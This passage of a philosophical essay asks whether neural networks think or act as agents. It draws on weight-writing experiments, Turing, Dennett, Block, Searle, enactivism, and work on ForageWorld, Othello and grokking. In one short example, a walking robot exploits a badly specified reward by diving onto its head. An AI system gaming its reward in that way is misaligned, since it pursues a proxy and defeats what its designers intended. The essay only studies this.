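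The same is possible on a large scale. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues searched an image network with random weights for connections worth keeping. They found a subnetwork that classified photographs about as accurately as a standard network trained in the usual way, although its weights still had their random starting values.

This network does have a history of learning, because feedback on labelled photographs determined which connections stayed. A connection was kept for what it contributed to correct answers, much as a weight is in ordinary training. The result therefore shows that a network can learn by selecting connections as well as by adjusting weights. It does not show that a network can do without learning, since nothing distinguished the useful connections from the rest before the search.

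### Weights written by GPT-6 Astra

Weights that nobody trained are a clearer challenge to the learning requirement. Hindustan Times reported that Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators published a post on 2 November 2026 claiming that GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of other networks. One of the networks it wrote plays Go, and Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, puts its size at about 1.5 million weights. Hindustan Times compared ordinary training to natural selection and Astra's changes to genetic engineering, which are close to the two alternatives in Dennett's objection.

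The Go network is an imperfect example of a network made without feedback. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra could run the network up to 50 times. Astra could therefore have used some of the results to correct its work. They did not test the Go result themselves, but they repeated an experiment with a miniature version of Breakout. In that experiment, Astra received the game's source code and wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without being able to run anything.

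Three of these networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. To check whether Astra was remembering an existing network, Goworek and colleagues asked it to write networks for versions of the game with left and right swapped or the board upside down. A network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on these versions, but Astra's new networks averaged 515, so it seems to have worked from the rules.

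The method was closer to programming than to training. The network from the original post has only 815 nonzero weights. Two of its units register the ball's direction, and four others compute where it will come down. The next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Two language models separately translated its weights into program code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested.

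Such a network is very unlikely to arise by chance. Even if only the signs of those 815 weights mattered, the probability of drawing that pattern at random would be about 1 in 10^245. Other patterns would also play well, but a random network is still very unlikely to be a Swampman, able to play well without having learned. In practice, weights that work without training have been designed by someone.

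This kind of design is still limited. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) report in *WeightBench* that leading models can write working control networks without running them but cannot yet repair language models. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to recognise handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 49.6%, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same design. Nobody knows a short set of rules for recognising a handwritten 9. Design therefore matches learning only where someone can state what the network should do. This difference in skill does not, however, show that only the trained network thinks.

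The philosophical problem does not depend on Astra, since *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which people constructed weights by hand or compiled them from programs. Astra's networks make the problem more vivid because one of them plays much better than a trained network with the same architecture, which scored only 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. On Butlin's view, only the weaker player, the trained network, is an agent. That network is probably a poor example of its kind, since a better-tuned version of the same algorithm has reached 679, though perhaps under different scoring.

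### Where a written network's purpose could come from

On Dretske's theory, Astra's Breakout network is like a thermostat. Its units control the paddle because their activity correlates with the ball's position, but Astra made that connection, so any function the units have comes from the designer. This seems right about function, since we can call a missed ball an error because Astra wrote the weights to make the paddle catch it. It is less clear that the source of the function settles whether the network acts, because a designer's intentions explain where a connection came from but not what it does now.

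Another reply is that the written network does depend on a history of learning, because Astra could write the weights only as a result of its own training. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged because Astra had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Goworek and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on programming tasks contributed.

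But if learning anywhere in the past were enough, a thermostat would qualify too, because the engineer who built it learned how metal responds to heat. To exclude the thermostat, a defender of the requirement has to say that learning must have shaped the connections through feedback on how they performed. Copied weights meet this standard, since the original network's successes and failures shaped them. The Breakout network does not, because Astra wrote it without testing it. The Go network might, if Astra used its test runs to make corrections. It seems odd that a few corrections could determine whether a machine acts, though Butlin's view that agency comes in degrees makes this easier to accept.

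Someone who thinks history does not matter would judge a system by its present organisation. Dennett takes the related position that it is right to attribute beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. Judging by present organisation can still distinguish the written network from a trained one. The trained Breakout networks used nearly all their weights, with a typical weight size of 0.08, while Astra's used about 4%, with a typical size of 10. Because the networks differ in structure as well as origin, we could judge them differently without relying on their histories.

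However, what a network's output does or stands for depends on something outside the network. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing. From the weights, Astra correctly inferred where the nine holes were but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. Ahmed moved the vehicle outputs of an image classifier to new positions and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to interpret the weights. It correctly identified which outputs belonged together, but its interpretation of every pair of classes was wrong. The outside factor could be the network's history, but it could also be the game or labels connected to the network now.

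The case for needing a history of learning is stronger when the question is what counts as success. Smith and colleagues' early reward led their walking robot to dive onto its head. The dive was a failure by the engineers' intentions, but it was what the robot had learned to do from the feedback that shaped its policy. The robot's present movements do not show which standard applies. An account based on learning settles this by identifying the robot's goal as the reward it received, which means the engineers had rewarded the wrong thing.

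This argument supports a weaker claim than Dretske's. A history of learning can help determine what a system's goals are and what its inner states have the function of indicating. The argument does not show that a system without such a history cannot think at all, and the difficulty of telling copies from imitations counts against making that history a requirement for thought.

The requirement also matters less for systems that keep learning while they act. AdA does this through its memory, although its weights are fixed. If someone wrote AdA's weights by hand, it would have no history at the start of its first trial, but by the second it would be choosing objects because of what had happened when it tried them. Swampman would also soon begin to learn from his mistakes. The strict requirement would still exclude a written network that never changes and remembers nothing, such as Astra's Breakout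 player, however many games it won.

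## Whether humanlike behaviour is enough to attribute cognition

If a network did act as people do, its history of learning could help determine what its goals were, but would not settle whether it thought. Philosophers have proposed other tests, some based only on behaviour, some on the processes that produce it, and some on whether anything is at stake for the system itself.

These tests concern different things. Cognition is the use of information to perceive, remember, infer and choose. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as feeling hungry. In principle, a machine could remember where food is and go to get it without feeling anything.

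### Turing and the polite convention

Turing argued in 1950 that we already rely on behaviour when we judge whether other people think. A machine might converse perfectly without having any thoughts, and only the machine could know, but the same doubt applies to other people. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing did not claim that success in his imitation game was the same as thinking. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that the question of whether a machine could succeed was "near enough for our present purposes" to the question of whether it thinks.

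But we have more than behaviour as evidence that other people think. Each of us knows that we ourselves think, and other people resemble us in their brains, bodies and upbringing as well as in what they say. A network lacks most of these similarities, and it may have been told to seem human, as were the two models that did best in the 2025 Turing tests. A defender of Turing can answer that people attributed thoughts to one another long before they knew what brains do, and that a difference in material matters only if there is some reason to believe that thinking depends on the material. This is a good answer for practical purposes, such as deciding whether to explain a mistake to the network, but it does not show that nothing besides behaviour could be relevant.

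### The intentional stance

Dennett gave behaviour a larger role. Someone who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would be sensible given them. In his view, if this predicts the system's behaviour well, it is right to say that the system has those beliefs and goals. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts this as the minimum standard for having a goal. A chess program can meet it, because an opponent may be helped to predict its moves by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

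The stance can be useful for predicting what AlphaZero will do. Predicting its exact move would require an enormous calculation, but someone who assumes only that it wants to win and knows how can predict that it will rarely lose.

One objection is that this makes goals too common, and Dung accepts that even bacteria have them in this minimal sense. Another is that it makes goals depend on the observer. A being that could calculate the effect of every weight would never need to mention goals, so they might only be a convenience for people who can't do the calculation.

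Dennett answers that a useful description picks out a real pattern. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that, by this test, a pattern in data is real if a description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts much better than chance. The pattern is there even for someone who has time to read the whole list.

The stance can also give us reason not to attribute a belief. If KataGo believed the general rule about capture and wanted to keep its stones, it would save the rings that attackers surround. It usually doesn't, so attributing that belief to it gives the wrong prediction. But the stance cannot distinguish two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation.

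### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block thought that two systems could behave alike but differ in intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he discusses psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. In a later essay, included in the course material for MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), he says that a series of movements might be a throw if it had one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if it had another.

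Block's main example is a machine that only looks up its replies. Its programmers would list every possible one-hour conversation and store those in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, but the programmers would have done all the thinking. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent.

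Nobody could build this machine. If only ten words could sensibly follow each word, there would be 10^100 sensible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that converses well for an hour therefore cannot be using a complete table, so its behaviour is evidence that it does something more intelligent. This supports Turing's more modest position. The imaginary machine still refutes a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, because a counterexample to a definition can be imaginary.

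*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection to Block. It accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals this. For example, one might point out that a lookup table made last year could not discuss this morning's news except by luck. Block could answer by enlarging the table to include an entry for every possible series of camera images, so that it would cover actions as well as words.

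### Why a trained network is not a table

Each weight in a trained network contributes to its responses to a great many inputs, and the network contains no list of situations and responses. Training could still teach a network to act as a lookup table. Freeborn cites experiments in which networks with millions of weights learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them.

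Freeborn illustrates the difference with a small transformer that learns to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 110 + 5 gives 2. He trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network had roughly 400,000 weights, more than enough to memorise the training pairs.

At first the network behaved like a table, almost perfect on the training pairs and poor on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost perfect, a delayed change that researchers call grokking. A table of the training pairs doesn't contain the other answers, so it could do no better than a random guess, which has a 1 in 113 chance of being right. Freeborn also found that the network's scores for possible answers had a regular structure that matched the sum of the two numbers.

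The rule is also far shorter than the table. Each entry in the table is one of 113 answers and takes log₂113, or about 6.8, bits to record, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. A line of code that adds two numbers and finds the remainder takes perhaps 200 bits. Freeborn considers this kind of compression necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. A network can also compress its data by relying on the wrong regularity, such as the background of a photograph.

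If a network had only memorised its responses, its success would show that it could store, retrieve and use information, as people do when they recite a multiplication table. But it would not show that the network could work out an answer, and it would be weak evidence of how the network would cope with anything new. Freeborn's test for memorisation is to change something that should not affect the answer and see whether the answer stays right. Many systems pass for some changes and fail for others. AdA could handle new worlds and new rules, for instance, while one of Wu and colleagues' robot arms could not cope with shadows.

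### The Chinese Room and the robot reply

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program cannot produce understanding by itself. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the book tells the man which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the characters in the questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese.

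Searle argues against strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that he contrasts it with weak AI, the view that computers only simulate thought, much as they simulate the weather.

A common objection is that the man is only part of the system. A single neuron does not understand English either, but the person it belongs to does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that a person would know if something inside them understood Chinese, which the objection denies.

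The robot reply to the Chinese room argument is more relevant to networks that act. According to this reply, the characters in the room lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a cup would appear when a cup was in view and help guide the robot's hand.

Searle answered that the reply concedes his main point, since it adds connections to the world and no longer relies on the program alone. He also imagined putting the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms. He follows the rules as before, without knowing where the characters come from, what they do, or that the camera is pointed at a cup.

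Learning changes part of this argument. People who understood Chinese wrote the rule book, so one could say that any meaning in the answers was theirs. A network that starts from random weights has no such author. Training gives it inner states that track cups because responding to cups earned reward, which is the kind of link that Dretske's theory requires.

Searle's main argument would still apply, however, because gradient descent is also a set of rules. The man could multiply the numbers, receive an error and correct the weights in his book by hand. The book might eventually control the robot well, but he would still not know what any of the numbers meant.

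It then looks even less safe to judge the system by the man, because the corrected book would contain information about cups that the man did not have and that no person had written into it. Searle could reply that this is information only to someone who can interpret it. He holds that any mechanism that produces intentionality, the property of being about something, must have causal powers equal to the brain's. But he does not specify which powers these are, so we cannot test whether a network has them.

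### What a reward signal lacks

Enactivists are more specific about what a network lacks. They link cognition to life, and in particular to self-maintenance. A living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive and dies if it fails, so conditions around it are good or bad for the cell itself. Dung notes that enactivists therefore attribute goals to all living things, including bacteria that avoid harmful substances.

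On this view, a reward signal does not make outcomes matter to a network. A low reward affects the network only by changing its weights, and if the designers reversed the reward's sign, the same learning program would learn to lose the game instead of winning it. The football robots needed charged batteries to play, but they did not learn to recharge them.

Designers can reward survival, but this may not be enough. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a simulated world called ForageWorld in which an agent has levels of health, food, drink and energy, and dies if its health reaches zero. At each step its reward is

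0.1 × (1 + h + f + d + e),

where each letter stands for one of the four levels and equals +1 when that level is above 5 and −1 when it is below. The agent receives 0.5 when all four are above 5, and −0.3 when all four are below. An enactivist can reply that this hunger is only another number. When the agent dies, a new episode begins with the same network. The network does not break down because the agent failed to eat.

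Defenders of artificial agency deny that an agent must be alive. Dung argues that a theory of agency should be neutral about a system's origin and material, because otherwise it would imply that a machine identical to a person in behaviour and function was not an agent. He allows that agency might depend on biology, but thinks this would have to be discovered empirically. He also says he assumes artificial agency is possible partly because doing so is useful for comparing systems, and a committed enactivist need not accept that reason.

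Human goals provide a better argument. Someone who stays up all night over a chess problem is pursuing a goal that does nothing for their survival. An enactivist can say that only living bodies could have developed such goals. That may be true of people, but it does not show that a machine could not acquire them in another way. The enactive argument is more convincing about whether anything matters to the network, because a machine could pursue a goal effectively even if failure was not bad for it.

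### Planning-like behaviour without a world model

If Block is right, researchers have to examine how a network produces its behaviour. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did this in ForageWorld, using methods from animal research. Their agents learned by a model-free method, which uses no world model, and relied on 512 recurrent units for memory.

ForageWorld has 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It eats cows, which become scarce where it has eaten, and drinks from lakes. It has to avoid predators and can sleep only when its energy is low. Every episode has a new map. The agents trained for 3 billion steps, and the researchers then froze their weights and tested them on maps they had never seen.

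The agents first explored in widening loops, somewhat like ants and bees, and later went straight back to places where they had found food. Across 7,978 choices about which place to revisit, five agents preferred places where they had seen more cows and places they had visited recently, and they tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. An agent without recurrent units often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The reward included nothing for exploring or returning, so the agents had learned a useful strategy that depended on memory.

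The researchers next looked for a map inside the network by fitting a linear formula to recover the agent's position, relative to its starting point, from the activity of the 512 units. They fitted the formula on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. It did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memory and planning.

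The evidence that a map emerged from reward alone is weak, because these networks were also trained to report their own position relative to the start. When the researchers removed this training, the formula did no better than chance, so they had trained the network to produce the information they later found. Without this training, the agents moved in much the same way but did worse in large arenas, so most of their planning-like movement did not depend on a map that the formula could read.

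Being able to predict an agent's future position does not show that it has a plan. A train's position and speed show roughly where it will be in a minute, but the train has no plan. An agent with regular habits could be as predictable as one that plans. The researchers did not report changing the activity that encoded position to see whether the agent went somewhere else.

Psychologists have a test that could help separate planning from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unpleasant to it while it is away from the lever. If the rat presses less as soon as it returns, before tasting the food again, it is taking the outcome into account, whereas pressing as before indicates habit. DQN would fail a test like this because it stores the values of actions without a separate record of what they lead to. A comparable test in ForageWorld would show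 whether an agent stops returning to a place after learning elsewhere that the food there is harmful.

### Changing a network's internal board

A network trained on the board game Othello provides stronger evidence that a network uses an internal model. As Freeborn describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. In Othello, a legal move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so the network needed some way to track the discs' positions.

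The researchers trained a second, small network to read the board from the first network's internal activity. When the training games were synthetic, it misidentified the contents of only about 2% of squares. The same method failed on a network with random weights, so the information had come from training. The researchers then altered the first network's activity to encode a different board, without changing the list of moves. The first network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

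This shows that the network used its internal board to choose its output, which the ForageWorld study did not show for its map. The result is good evidence of one part of cognition, an internal model that guides a response, but weaker evidence of agency, because the network had learned only to predict moves and was not rewarded for winning.

### Curve fitting and understanding

The computer scientist Judea Pearl said that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". Bishop (2021) quotes this remark in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* and goes further, claiming that no machine can understand anything merely by computing.

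Freeborn accepts that networks fit curves. If a network's units replace negative numbers with zero, it divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. Its output is a surface made of many flat pieces, and training moves these pieces closer to the data. He denies that this rules out understanding, since the surface may fit well because it has captured the structure behind the data.

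On his account, a system understands a property of something when it has an internal model that tracks the property without memorising it. The model must have stable links to the thing it represents, and the system must be able to derive predictions from the model. Such understanding comes in degrees and does not require consciousness.

Freeborn gives an example that uses Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One network learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. A second system assumed that Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse and learned the details of the orbit. It estimated the eccentricity, a measure of how far the ellipse is from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Both systems fitted curves to data, but only the second represented an orbit. Freeborn acknowledges that he supplied the ellipse, which was one of Kepler's great discoveries,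 so the example shows much less about what a network could find for itself than about what it could represent.

Freeborn thinks networks often understand things through a patchwork of rules that each work only in some situations. Once these rules together work well enough, training does little to replace them with a general rule. He cites research on language models that did arithmetic with a collection of rough methods, rather than from memory or by a general rule. KataGo's trouble with rings fits this description well. He points out that much human understanding is also a patchwork. Someone can catch a ball without knowing any physics, but would probably miss it on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

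His definition is deliberately undemanding, and it can give a network too much credit. In one example, a network learns a formula whose zero points form a ring-shaped surface. Freeborn says that the system understands that the surface has one hole, but a separate program has to extract the surface and count the holes. The network's output contains enough information to answer the question, but the network can't answer it alone.

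Pearl's criticism also concerns causes, which Freeborn mostly leaves aside. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not produce one. A network that only observed barometers could predict storms well without learning this, while one that could push the needle might learn it when no storm followed. Reinforcement learning therefore partly answers Pearl's criticism, at least for the things a network can affect during training.

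Bishop says that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between its training examples. The Othello and addition networks are evidence against this, since one organised its examples by the state of the board and the other by the sum. But no experiment of this kind could refute his wider claim that computation never amounts to understanding, because whatever researchers found inside the network would be more computation.

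### Agency and consciousness

Dung separates agency into five dimensions, so that one system can have more of it in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | Reinforcement learner in a video game | Language model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states | Yes, maximising reward | Yes, predicting text accurately |
| Autonomy: acting without outside prompting | Yes | No, it waits for a prompt |
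| Efficacy: affecting the world without help | Low, because its world is virtual | None, because a person has to act on its text |
| Planning: learned use of steps towards a later goal | At least a little | Limited if it forgets each conversation |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons it can reflect on | Not established | Not established |

The ForageWorld agents have the first four dimensions to some degree. Their return to remembered places is also evidence of cognition, whether or not they plan. Language agents with tools now have more efficacy than the table suggests, because they can run programs and change files. The fifth is much more demanding. Dung thinks a system meets it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. Searching ahead, which Butlin counts as acting for reasons, falls short of this.

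None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition. Dung leaves open whether a system could have all of them without being conscious, or whether some kinds of agency in fact depend on consciousness. The experiments in ForageWorld and Othello do not help decide this, because a system could remember a place or track a board with or without being conscious.

Conversation is not good evidence of consciousness either. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said. But LaMDA had learned from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could have produced similar descriptions whether or not it had feelings.
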